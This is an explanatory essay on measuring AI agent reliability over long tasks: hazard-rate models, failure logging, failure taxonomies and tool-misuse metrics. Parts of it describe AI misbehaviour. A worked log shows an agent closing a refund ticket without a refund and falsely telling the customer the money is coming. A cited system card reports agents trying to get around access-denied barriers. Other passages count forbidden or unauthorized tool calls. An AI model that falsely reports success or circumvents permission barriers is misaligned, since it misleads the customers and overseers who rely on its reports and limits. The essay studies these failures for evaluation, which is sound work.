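Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation for METR's original results. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured in human time. This is the pⁿ model with minutes in place of steps, and success declines like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

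P(t) = 2^(−t/h).

The 50% horizon h is the half-life. An agent with a half-life of two hours succeeds on 25% of four-hour tasks and 71% of one-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is log(0.8)/log(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon.

Later models fall well below the predicted ratio of 0.32. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.18. For o3, the figures are 92 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, were 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes, a ratio of 0.07. In March, METR corrected its fitting method, which lowered some recent 50% horizons by up to a fifth. With Cotra's figure of 12 hours for the 50% horizon and an unchanged 80% horizon, the ratio would still be only 0.09.

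Ord has since changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a reanalysis in which the hazard rate, meaning the chance of failing in the next minute, falls as tasks get longer. It uses the Weibull distribution, which adds one parameter, k:

P(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. Estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. Newer models had a lower hazard overall, but k hardly changed.

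| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-eighth of the 50% horizon | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Eight times the 50% horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon, close to GPT-5's ratio of 0.18. Compared with a constant hazard, a k of 0.6 predicts higher success rates on very long tasks, but near-certain success only on much shorter ones. For GPT-5, it reduces the 99% horizon from about two minutes to seven seconds.

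Neither number can be trusted much. Ord notes that METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, and that their estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of about 20. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the estimate.

The hazard rate can also fall without an agent becoming more reliable as it works. These curves use only each task's length and whether the run succeeded, not when it went wrong. Suppose an agent has a constant 5% risk of failure per hour on half of its tasks and a constant 50% risk on the other half. Its average risk is 27.5% in the first hour but only 8% by the fifth, because most of the runs that haven't failed by then are on the easier tasks.

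There is good evidence that differences between tasks matter this much. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of all sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. They would have expected about 60% if human time alone had determined the chance of success and each run had been independent. A 50% horizon therefore mostly describes a mixture of tasks an agent can do and tasks it can't, rather than an even chance of success on each task.

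### Ten open models on 396 tasks

METR's curve summarizes all task lengths at once. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) sorted 396 tasks into four groups by estimated human time: up to 5 minutes, 5–30 minutes, 30–120 minutes, and 120 minutes or more. Every group has 33 tasks each in software engineering, web research and document processing. They tested ten open models three times per task with each of two scaffolds, and completed 23,392 runs.

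They propose four measures:

- **The reliability decay curve** plots pass^k (success in all k runs) against task length.
- **The variance amplification factor** is the variance of success on long tasks divided by the variance on short tasks.
- **The graceful degradation score** is the weighted share of subtasks completed correctly, the same kind of partial credit that OSWorld 2.0 uses.
- **The meltdown onset point** is the step at which the agent's choice of tools suddenly becomes disordered.

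The definition of the decay curve uses pass^k, but the published curves show the average success rate of single runs. With the basic scaffold, that average fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 59.8%, 50.5% and 52.1% on the three groups of longer tasks.

Between the shortest and longest tasks, the partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Khanal and colleagues offer a plausible explanation based on the number of steps. A document task that takes a person 45–60 minutes may need only 4–8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15–25. Much of the human time on documents goes into reading, which a model does in a single call. Human time is therefore a poor substitute for the number of steps when comparing different kinds of work.

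Some rankings reversed as tasks got longer:

| Model | Success on the shortest tasks | Success on the longest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 66.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 54.5% |

The leads on the shortest tasks are too small to be meaningful, since each figure has a margin of at least 4 points. The gaps on the longest tasks are much more convincing. A buyer who tested only short tasks would have rated Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B as equals, although they were 20 points apart on the longest ones. The paper's claim that Llama recovers to third or fourth place is overstated, because its results put the model seventh on the shortest tasks and sixth on the longest.

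Model rankings also reversed between kinds of work. On tasks of 30 minutes or more, Llama 3.3 70B beat Mistral Small 3.2 in web research by 68.2% to 45.5%, but lost in software engineering by 12.1% to 69.7%.

### Problems with two of the measures

Khanal and colleagues found that the four strongest models had the highest variance amplification, between 2.37 and 2.60, and they call this a sign of capability. Simple arithmetic explains most of it. Because the variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), the success rates alone nearly determine the factor. For the published figures, the paper combined the two shorter groups and the two longer ones:

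| Model | Success, shorter tasks | Success, longer tasks | Reported factor | Factor from success rates alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.37 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The paper advises choosing models with both a high success rate on long tasks and a high factor. Requiring a high factor can favor the worse agent. An agent that succeeded 99% of the time at every task length would have a factor of 1, while one whose success rate fell from 99% to 90% as tasks got longer would have a factor of about 9.

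The meltdown measure uses entropy, a number that is low when an agent keeps using the same tool and high when it spreads its calls over many. For five consecutive calls, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of those calls that went to tool i. A meltdown begins when H exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier. By this measure, DeepSeek V3 melted down in 19% of its runs on the longest tasks and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%, although they had two of the best partial-credit scores. Most of the weaker models never melted down. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes spiral out of control.

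The threshold suggests a simpler explanation. Five calls to three different tools give at most 1.52 bits of entropy, and five calls to four different tools give 1.92, so an agent crosses the threshold whenever it uses at least four tools in five calls. A competent coding agent might list a folder, read a file, edit it and run the tests, which takes four tools. An agent stuck repeating one failed search has an entropy of zero, so the measure misses it, even though the paper's own description of a meltdown includes looping over the same calls. An evaluator would learn more by searching the event log for repeated requests with the same arguments.

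### Why long runs fail

Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than the pⁿ model predicts because one mistake leads to others. They treat a task of 30–120 minutes as four times as long as one of the shortest tasks, so the predicted success rate is p⁴, where p is the success rate on the shortest tasks. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks, which predicts 33.0% on the 30–120 minute tasks, but it succeeded on only 22.2% of them.

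However, the same calculation for all ten models gives the opposite result. Eight of them did better than p⁴ on these tasks. Mistral Small 3.2 had a predicted success rate of 29.5% but succeeded 62.6% of the time. The average success rate also stopped falling between the two longest groups. This pattern looks more like Ord's falling hazard than mistakes that multiply. The factor of four is an assumption, so the test is weak evidence for either explanation.

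The share of GLM-4.5 Air runs that ended before completing any subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. For DeepSeek V3, it rose from 2% to 11%. Khanal and colleagues interpret this as evidence that agents persist in their errors. It could equally mean that long tasks are harder to start, because there is more to read and there are more ways to misunderstand the request. Either way, these runs didn't fail because small mistakes gradually built up near the end.

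The harness may have caused some of the failures, because it stopped any run that reached 120,000 input tokens. If that total includes text the scaffold resends, an agent that adds 1,000 tokens per call reaches the limit after 15 calls. Some runs lasted longer than that, so the limit didn't affect all runs equally, but it would tend to cut off long tasks first. In a trial run, three free models used up their daily quota after the short tasks and before the long ones, which inflated their success rates by up to 15%. Running the tasks in random order would have spread the missing runs more evenly between short and long tasks.

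Comparing short tasks with long ones can't isolate the effect of earlier errors, because the tasks themselves differ. A better experiment would hold the remaining work constant and change only the history. For the shop's refund check, an evaluator could save a run at step 50 and restart it from three versions of the conversation:

1. The original, with 50 correct steps.
2. The same conversation with ten wrong results planted in it, but an unchanged database.
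3. The original plus harmless text that doubles its length.

If success falls only in the version with planted errors, errors in the context cause more errors. If it falls in the longer version, length alone lowers the success rate. The evaluator would need to repeat each restart many times and check that the planted errors don't change what a correct agent should do next.

Letting an agent keep notes doesn't necessarily help. Khanal and colleagues' other scaffold let the agent save observations to a scratchpad, which appeared in every prompt. On tasks of 30 minutes or more, no model improved, and Kimi K2.5's partial-credit score fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Saving notes uses up steps, and resending them uses up tokens, so the limits on each run may explain part of the loss. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra did far better when the setup kept its earlier reasoning and summarized long conversations.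 Memory seems to help when it saves the model from redoing work, which a scratchpad that duplicates the conversation doesn't do.

Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting a long task into short segments and restarting the agent at each boundary. They calculate that this would bring the success rate on the longest tasks close to the rate on the shortest. That can't be right if every segment has to succeed. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 92.9% of the shortest tasks, so it would complete four such segments in a row only 74% of the time, below the 79.8% it achieved on the longest tasks without splitting.

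Splitting a long task into segments helps if something checks each segment before the next begins. If the check catches every failure and the agent gets one independent second attempt, each segment succeeds 99.5% of the time and all four succeed 98% of the time. In practice the gain would be smaller, because an agent that fails a segment once will often fail it again.

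## Event logs and failure categories

To explain why a long run failed, an evaluator needs a record detailed enough for somebody else to reconstruct the run. A conversation transcript usually isn't enough. In Jarmak's example, an agent sends the same payment instruction twice. The transcript shows both requests, but it usually doesn't show whether the payment service acted on both or whether the first response got lost on the way back.

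### What the log has to contain

A third party needs at least:

- identifiers for the task, the run, the agent configuration and every step, with each retry linked to the attempt it repeats
- the start and end time of each event
- the full arguments and response of every tool call, plus the version of the response that the scaffold passed to the model
- any fault that the harness injected, and whether the affected request took effect
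- the state of the environment before and after each step that could change it
- the number of tokens that each model call used
- the reason the run ended

The state matters because a command can return an error after changing some files. Jarmak also recommends separating observations, such as error codes, from interpretations that may be wrong, such as the model's statement that a file is missing.

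Here is a shortened log of another run at ticket 902. This time the harness makes the first valid refund request time out.

| Entry | Time | Event | Details | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:00 | Run starts | Ticket 902, run 5, agent version 3.2, limit of 12 tool calls | Ticket open, no refund |
| 2–9 | 0:02 | Calls 1–4 and responses | Ticket, policy, order 4471, photo | Unchanged |
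| 10 | 0:21 | Call 5 | Refund $38 on order 4471 to card 2260 | Unchanged |
| 11 | 0:22 | Response | Error: card not on file | Unchanged |
| 12 | 0:25 | Call 6 | Refund $38 on order 4471 to card 2206 | Unchanged |
| 13 | 0:25 | Injected fault | Timeout; the request never reaches the payment service | Unchanged |
| 14 | 0:55 | Response | Error: timed out | Unchanged |
| 15 | 0:58 | Call 7 | Set ticket 902 to "resolved" | Ticket resolved, no refund |
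| 16 | 0:59 | Response | Ticket updated | Unchanged |
| 17 | 1:02 | Message | "Your refund is on its way" | Unchanged |
| 18 | 1:02 | Run ends | Agent stopped; 7 of 12 calls; 21,400 input and 900 output tokens | Unchanged |
| 19 | 1:03 | Grade | Fail: no refund on order 4471 | |

The full log would also include the input and output of all eight model calls. Without entry 13, a reader couldn't tell whether the timeout was part of the test or a real outage, or whether the request had reached the payment service.

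### What Inspect and OpenTelemetry leave out

According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*, Inspect has separate event types for model calls, tool calls, sandbox commands, scores and limits. A tool event records the arguments, the result, any error, the times and whether Inspect shortened the result. A limit event records which limit ended the run. Other software can read these logs. For example, Transluce provides functions that load them into Docent, the tool the HAL team used to search its logs.

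Inspect covers most of the list above, but it has some gaps. It cuts the recorded input and output of sandbox commands to 100 lines. Its state events track changes to Inspect's own record of the task, so a new refund in the shop's database appears only if the evaluator adds code to log it. Inspect also has no event type for injected faults. Evaluators can record them in general-purpose "info" events, but they may format them differently. A missing entry also doesn't prove that nothing happened. The UK AI Security Institute recently fixed one bug that made Inspect drop sandbox events and another that made truncated logs read as empty.

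OpenTelemetry is an open standard for monitoring software. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation, such as a model call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* recommends recording token counts and requires an error type when an operation fails. Recording messages, standing instructions and tool definitions is optional, partly because messages can contain personal data. In this format, messages also include tool requests and results, so a developer who leaves out messages may lose those unless another span records them.

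The agent conventions have no fields for the state of the environment, injected faults or the limit that ended a run. They have a field for why the model stopped generating text, but it can show a normal finish even when that call used up the budget and ended the run. The conventions are still changing. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by August 21 (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*).

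Inspect is the better starting point for evaluation. OpenTelemetry makes more sense for a deployed agent whose records must work with a company's existing monitoring. With either, the evaluator has to add the faults and the environment's state.

### Which step failed?

The last visible error in a log is often the result of an earlier mistake. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal et al., 2026) describes a run in which an agent treated a PDF as downloaded when it was not, and planned its work around the file. At step 51, a safety filter blocked the agent. The automated diagnosis identified the filter as the cause of the failure, but the actual cause was the agent's error about the download.

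To separate causes from symptoms, Jarmak suggests asking whether the later failure could still have happened in the same way if the step had been correct and everything before it had stayed the same. If not, the step is a plausible cause. If so, the step is probably a symptom, or the log is missing something.

Several steps in one run can pass this test, so researchers need a further rule for choosing among them, and they have chosen different ones:

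- Who&When, a 2025 dataset of failures in multi-agent systems, generally marks the first mistake.
- Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, mark the first subtask that the agent fails, and ignore slips that it corrects itself.
- Barke and colleagues mark the first failure from which the agent doesn't recover.
- Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, mark the "decisive" error, meaning the failure that best explains the bad outcome. It can come later than the first mistake.

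The first mistake in the log above is the wrong card in entry 10, but the agent corrected it on the next call. The failure it didn't recover from is probably entry 15, where it closed the ticket instead of trying the refund again. Jarmak's test gives the same result, because with the right card in entry 10, the timeout would have hit that request instead, and the rest of the run could have gone the same way.

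### Three taxonomies

Song and colleagues labeled 142 failed runs by hand, using six failure categories. The runs came from three OpenAI models in five environments, including airline bookings, a file system and medical records. Two categories cover exploration (the agent doesn't find the information it needs, or loses track of where it is). Three cover the use of information (the agent mishandles a tool's output, breaks a business rule, or doesn't follow the user's instructions). The sixth covers running out of turns or tokens.

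Knowing the failed subtask made some failures easy to fix. The medical agents often didn't realize that a tool returned only part of a patient's records. Song and colleagues changed the tool so its response included the total number of records, and this kind of failure fell from ten runs to none on the 30 tasks they had analyzed.

A failure's category may not identify its cause. For example, some agents averaged a list of times incorrectly, which counts as mishandling a tool's output. When Song and colleagues gave the same model only the list, it consistently calculated the average correctly. They attribute the error to the other material in the agent's context, so a developer who concluded that the model couldn't do arithmetic would try to fix the wrong problem.

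Barke and colleagues labeled 170 failed runs from 11 settings and used nine categories:

- not following instructions or the plan
- inventing information
- making an invalid tool call
- misreading a tool's output
- misunderstanding the user's goal
- lacking information from the user
- having no tool for the request
- hitting a safety block
- meeting a system failure

The annotators first marked every failure in a run and then chose the critical one. This matters a lot in long runs, which can contain many failures. The 44 runs from Magentic-One, a multi-agent system for web and file tasks, contained 295 failures, an average of 6.7 per run. Labeling all 170 runs took 62.5 hours, or about 22 minutes each.

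The AgentRx software tries to automate this work. It writes checks based on the tool descriptions, the policy (if there is one) and the earlier steps, applies them to each step, and gives a model judge a list of the violations. In one retail run, for example, a check counted the available T-shirts in a tool's response and compared the result with the number the agent had told the customer.

Bi and colleagues divide ten categories of failure into three groups. Reasoning failures include missing context and ignored instructions. Control-flow failures include loops, stopping too early and continuing after the task is done. Action failures include badly formed tool calls and actions that contradict the agent's reasoning. Their software, AgentScope, turns the log into a graph of steps, uses a narrow question to check for each kind of failure, and then selects the decisive failure from the candidates.

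The test used 303 failed runs, made by injecting failures into successful ones. The failing step in each run was therefore known, but injected failures may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

### How accurately software finds the step

The table compares each method with a plain model judge that reads the whole log at once.

| Failed runs | Number of runs | Plain judge, exact step | New method, exact step | New method, category |
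|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barke and colleagues: Magentic-One | 44 | 32.6% | 36.4% | 46.2% |
| Barke and colleagues: τ-bench retail | 39 | 29.9% | 42.7% | 47.0% |
| Barke and colleagues: mix of earlier datasets | 45 | 51.9% | 61.5% | 59.3% |
| Barke and colleagues: cloud service incidents | 42 | 80.2% | 82.5% | 65.9% |
| Bi and colleagues: injected failures | 303 | 0.7–3.6% | 28.4–35.0% | 41.6–45.9% |
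| Bi and colleagues: Who&When | 184 | 3.5–27.0% | 22.4–38.1% | |

The 82.5% is less impressive than it looks because the cloud runs have a median of only three steps, so even a random guess would often be right. The AgentRx abstract reports an average improvement of 75% over prior work, meaning an adapted version of an older method. AgentRx gains between 2 and 13 points over the plain judge. Even those gains are slightly overstated, because each figure comes from whichever version of the software did best on those runs.

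AgentScope's lead on the injected failures is much larger, but Bi and colleagues built that dataset around their own categories and definition of a decisive error. On Who&When, with GPT-5.1 as the underlying model, AgentScope did no better than an older method that reads the log step by step. Bi and colleagues explain that AgentScope often picked a later step in the same chain of errors, while Who&When labels the first mistake. A method's accuracy therefore depends partly on whether it is designed to find the same step that the dataset labels as the error.

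A stronger model isn't necessarily better at diagnosis. In these tests, GPT-5.1 wasn't consistently more accurate than the older GPT-4o, though newer models may do better.

For now, such software is most useful for finding where a person should start reading. AgentScope located the injected failure to within three steps about half the time. One version of AgentRx costs about $0.18 per run, far cheaper than 22 minutes of an expert's time. But I wouldn't rely on either one to determine the cause if the answer affects what a developer rebuilds or whether a task stays in a benchmark.

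### Shared categories or local ones?

A shared list of failure categories lets evaluators compare agents and follow one agent over time. If each new version of the shop's agent had its own list, "planning errors" might drop only because the definition had changed.

Some evidence suggests that a shared list of failure categories is feasible. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, collected more than 60 named kinds of failure from 27 papers and grouped them into six clusters. They found that research teams working separately had often arrived at overlapping categories, although they admit another team might draw the boundaries differently. Barke and colleagues developed their nine categories on three kinds of system, then used the list unchanged to label 45 runs from other datasets.

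The case for local categories is that a general list can't anticipate every system's roles and subject matter. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to derive categories from a system's own logs. The models propose categories for the whole system, for particular roles and for the subject matter, then merge duplicates. Four model labelers then apply the list to logs that the process hasn't used, and the list is ready once they agree well enough.

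On a set of logs that experts had labeled, the derived categories matched the experts' labels better than the dataset's own handmade list did (0.68 compared with 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Across lists for six different subjects, any two lists shared on average only 14% of their categories, partly because two of the three levels are local by design.

A derived list of failure categories may have only a small practical advantage over a good fixed list. A coding agent solved 60% of 50 tasks with free-text feedback on its failures, 68% with feedback based on a fixed list, and 70% with feedback based on its own derived list. The last two results differ by one task.

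The sensible compromise is a short shared list of categories with local subcategories. The shop could file "refunded without opening the photo" under planning errors and still compare its total for planning errors with other people's. To find the subcategories, Jarmak recommends reading about 100 varied logs (an untested rule of thumb) in full, including some apparent successes, and grouping the notes into five to ten themes.

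### A minimum list

Six categories cover most of what a reader of an evaluation needs to know.

| Category | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Tool misuse | The agent made a wrong, malformed, forbidden or needlessly harmful call, or misread a response |
| Planning error | The calls were well formed, but the agent chose the wrong steps, order or stopping point |
| Failed recovery | After a fault or an error of its own, the agent didn't reach the correct final state |
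| False report of success | The agent claimed a result that the environment contradicts |
| Limit reached | The budget ran out while the agent was still making progress |
| Environment or grader fault | An unplanned fault made the task impossible, or the grader rejected correct work |

These categories overlap, so each failed run should get one main cause and any other labels that apply. The evaluator should check for environment and grader faults first, because a broken dependency or test can make a correct action look wrong, as Jarmak points out. An injected fault doesn't count as an environment fault if a good agent could have handled it.

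"False report" is usually an additional label, since the task has normally gone wrong before the agent makes the false claim. "Limit reached" is the main cause only if a larger budget would plausibly have helped. An agent that repeats the same search until it reaches its limit at the twelfth call has made a planning error. If the cause can't be determined from the log, the right label is "unresolved", with a note of what evidence was missing.

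At first sight, five of the six categories fit the run in the log. The agent entered the wrong card (tool misuse), closed the ticket before the refund existed (planning error), didn't handle the timeout (failed recovery) and told the customer that the money was coming (false report). The timeout looks like an environment fault. Only "limit reached" clearly doesn't fit, because the agent had five calls left.

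The log rules out most of these as the main cause. Entry 13 shows that the timeout was deliberate, and a second attempt would have worked. The wrong card did not affect the result. That leaves planning error and failed recovery, both of which describe entry 15. One rule for such ties is to choose failed recovery when a proper response to the fault would have prevented the error. The main cause is therefore failed recovery, and the additional labels are tool misuse and false report.

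The scaffold might also have passed the timeout to the model as an empty response. The label would still be failed recovery, because the scaffold is part of the agent, but the developer should then repair the scaffold. The developer can tell whether this happened only from the recorded model input, which OpenTelemetry makes optional.

### Do labelers agree?

Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

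κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which two labelers agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. The correction can be large. In an example from Jarmak, two graders agree on 90% of cases, but because both pass nearly everything, they would agree on 82% by chance. Their κ is only 0.44.

In a study by Barke and colleagues, three people labeled the same 30 runs and agreed very closely (average κ = 0.89). They probably also developed the categories, so newcomers might agree less. Agreement also depends on what people are labeling. In RetryRealistic, a study of recovery from tool failures, it was 0.91 for outcomes but only 0.58 for behavior.

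Models agree with people less well. Jarmak cites a 2026 taxonomy of 41 kinds of failure. The best of four model judges using it reached a κ of 0.76 against human labels. The automated methods in the table above chose the right category 42% to 66% of the time. Even high agreement shows only that labelers apply the definitions in the same way, and they could all be wrong about the cause.

### What this means for published percentages

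The simplest problem with failure percentages is that they often come from small samples. Barke and colleagues report that missing information from the user caused 33.3% of failures on τ-bench's retail tasks, or 13 of 39 runs. Even if every label is correct, the 95% interval is about 21% to 49%. The figure is also weak evidence about other agents, since the same category caused none of the failures in the Magentic-One runs.

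Labeling more runs with a model narrows the interval but doesn't remove the model's errors. Let s be the share of true planning errors that a judge detects, and f the share of other failures that it wrongly calls planning errors. If the true share of planning errors is q, the judge reports

r = sq + f(1 − q).

Suppose that s is 60%, f is 15% and q is 20%. The judge reports 24%, which is close to the truth. If a new version of the agent then cuts the true share to 10%, the judge reports 19.5%, so halving the problem looks like a modest improvement. An evaluator who has estimated s and f from a sample labeled by hand can correct for this with

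q = (r − f) / (s − f).

The estimates apply only to the definitions that were in use at the time. Changing a category means checking the judge again.

Readers also need to know whether a percentage measures how often an error occurred or how often it caused the failure. HAL reports that agents broke an explicit instruction in more than 60% of failed tasks on two benchmarks. This figure measures how often the error occurred, and some of those tasks may have failed for another reason.

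Finally, a category's share of failures can rise while an agent improves. Before Song and colleagues changed the medical environment, GPT-4.1 failed 11 of the 30 tasks they had analyzed, none of them because it ran out of turns or tokens. Afterwards it failed five, four of them because it hit one of those limits. Failures from hitting a limit rose from 0% to 80% of all failures but only from 0% to 13% of all tasks, while the total failure rate fell from 37% to 17%. It is therefore better to publish the number of runs in each category along with the total number of runs, including successful ones.

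## Tool misuse

"Tool misuse" covers mistakes with very different consequences. If the shop's agent leaves out the order number, the refund tool rejects the request, but if the agent enters another customer's order number, the shop loses money. So it makes sense to split these mistakes into six kinds, each with its own check and rate.

| Kind | Example | Check | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Issues a voucher instead of a refund | Compare the tool with those that could advance the task at that point | Wrong-tool calls ÷ all calls |
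| Malformed arguments | Leaves out the order number | Compare the request with the tool's specification | Rejected calls ÷ all calls |
| Valid arguments, wrong meaning | Refunds order 4417 instead of 4471 | Compare each value with the ticket and the order record | Calls with a wrong value ÷ well-formed calls |
| Forbidden or unauthorized call | Refunds an order delivered 45 days ago, when the policy allows 30 | Test each call against the policy and the agent's permissions | Runs with a violation ÷ runs in which the rule applied |
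| Needless repetition | Reads the same order five times | Search the event log for identical requests that had no reason to return anything new | Repeated calls ÷ all calls |
| Misread output | Treats "refund pending review" as "refund processed" | Compare the response with the agent's next call and message | Misread responses ÷ all responses |

Ordinary code can catch malformed arguments, but most of the other checks require some knowledge of the task. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) divides wrong-tool errors into three types: inventing a plausible tool name, confusing two similar tools (such as `send_sms` and `send_email`), and picking an unrelated tool. An invented name is usually harmless because the scaffold has no such tool to run. But if the model picks the wrong real tool, the scaffold will run it, and a customer might get a text message instead of an email.

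Some lists of tool-use errors omit the most serious kinds. ToolScan, a 2024 scheme described by Albayaydh and colleagues, has seven types, including wrong argument names, wrong values and repeated calls, but none for forbidden calls or misread output. A forbidden call can be correctly formed, help with the task and leave the database unchanged. For example, *AgentS4D* (2026) counts reading a file or record as unauthorized access if the current task doesn't authorize the agent to read it.

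Misreading a tool's output can be common when the output is confusing. When Song and colleagues ran tests on 30 tasks, ten of the failed runs came from misreading partial patient records.

Repetition is harder to judge, since one retry after a timeout is sensible. *CRITICTOOL* (2025) warns that an agent may retry endlessly when a connection fails or it lacks permission. *PruneTIR* (2026) found that when models fix a bad call, they usually do so within a few turns. Models that haven't fixed it by then tend to get stuck, sometimes until they run out of turns. Several failed attempts at the same call are therefore a much better warning sign than one.

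A single turn can also contain several errors, as when an agent calls a tool too early and leaves out an argument it doesn't have yet. *ToolCritic* (2025) records only the main error in such cases. Counting every error in the same log would give a higher error rate, so evaluators need to publish their counting rule.

### How the denominator can reverse a comparison

Suppose two agents each handle 100 tickets. Agent A makes 5 calls per ticket, and 25 of its 500 calls are wrong, each on a different ticket. Agent B makes 20 calls per ticket, and 60 of its 2,000 calls are wrong, all from ten runs in which it got stuck.

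| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per call | 5% | 3% | B |
| Errors per run | 0.25 | 0.60 | A |
| Runs with at least one error | 25% | 10% | B |

Errors per call help a developer who is improving the tools. Errors per run matter more if each error costs money, and the share of runs with an error matters more if a person has to review every affected ticket. Extra harmless calls also lower the rate per call. If A added five harmless lookups to every run, its rate would fall from 5% to 2.5% with the same 25 errors.

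Some rates apply only to runs that reached a particular situation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which every run starts just after the agent meets a barrier, such as an access-denied error. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra tried to get around the barrier in 19% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 64%. If GPT-6 Astra met such a barrier in one run out of 50, a 19% rate would mean that it tried to get around one in about 0.4% of all runs.

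Refusals can also distort a comparison, because an agent that does nothing can't choose the wrong tool. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) gives wrong-tool figures of 24.07% for Grok-4 and 8.02% for Gemini-2.0-Thinking, both older models. But its figures for wrongly refusing or avoiding a task are 3.72% for Grok-4 and 24.56% for Gemini, so Gemini's combined figure is higher, at 32.6% compared with 27.8%. These percentages appear to be shares of each model's errors, not of its calls or tasks, so a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors.

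Agents that make more bad tool calls tend to fail more often. *PruneTIR* found this for both the number and the proportion of bad calls, and *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) found it for most models, most strongly for GPT-5. Differences in task difficulty probably explain some of this correlation.

### ToolMisuseBench

Sigdel and Baral designed ToolMisuseBench to test tool misuse and recovery. It has 6,800 tasks: 5,000 for training, 800 for development and 1,000 for the public test. The tasks are split equally among four domains: editing records, retrieving information, handling files and scheduling. All the tools are simulators that run offline. Their measure of budgeted success, S(k), counts only tasks solved within k calls.

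Each task specifies an instruction, the tools, a starting state, the success criteria, a fault plan, and limits on steps, tool calls and retries. The agent makes one call per step. The grader checks the final state and can require a minimum number of calls or successful calls.

The fault plan determines what goes wrong and when. A fault can hit a particular tool, the third call, or any call whose arguments match a pattern. It can also occur at random, with a fixed seed so that an evaluator can replay the run exactly. There are five types of fault:

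- **Schema drift:** the tool starts to expect different arguments.
- **Rate limit:** the tool rejects requests because there have been too many.
- **Timeout:** the tool takes too long to respond.
- **Authorization failure:** the agent lacks permission.
- **Rewritten errors:** the error message becomes ambiguous or misleading.

Sigdel and Baral tested three scripted agents, none of which uses a language model, on the 1,000 public tasks. The first follows fixed rules, the second also repairs common argument errors, and the third adds a simple policy check.

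| | Fixed rules | With repairs | With repairs and policy check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, all tasks | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Success, timeouts | 49.9% | 50.2% | 50.2% |
| Success, schema drift | 50.3% | 49.7% | 49.7% |
| Success, authorization failures | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Success, rate limits | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recovery, all tasks | 0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Calls per task | 2.95 | 3.25 | 3.25 |

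The uniform 25% is the average of two success rates near 50% and two of zero, so it depends on the mix of faults. The same scripts would succeed about 50% of the time in a test with only timeouts and schema drift. The paper reports no separate result for rewritten errors.

The zeros are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report any agent that solved those tasks. If an agent lacks permission, the best response may be to stop and tell the user, but a grader that requires a changed record would mark that as a failure. A known solution would show that the tasks can be solved.

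Adding repairs raised recovery from zero to about 50% on both timeouts and schema drift, but success on those tasks barely changed. The repairs apparently just got more calls through, so "recovery" here doesn't mean reaching a correct final state. The policy check made no difference to any of these results, and Sigdel and Baral concede that it was too narrow.

They also conclude that poor policy and planning limited success more than the budget did, but scripts that barely plan are weak evidence for this. The results also show little about tool misuse, because the published tables omit the rate of invalid calls, which the benchmark records.

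The 5,000 training tasks contain only about 2,800 different instructions (56%), so the task count may overstate their variety. The benchmark is still promising because its faults are repeatable and it accepts any agent with a simple interface. But the published results mostly show that the software works, and a buyer can't learn anything from them about current agents.

### Stricter tool descriptions

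In a companion study, *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) tested whether clearer tool descriptions reduce misuse by comparing three ways to describe the same tools. The first used ordinary prose. The second used a schema, a machine-readable specification of each argument's name, type and permitted values. The third used the schema plus detailed error messages that identified the faulty field. They generated the prose and the schema from the same source so that neither contained more information.

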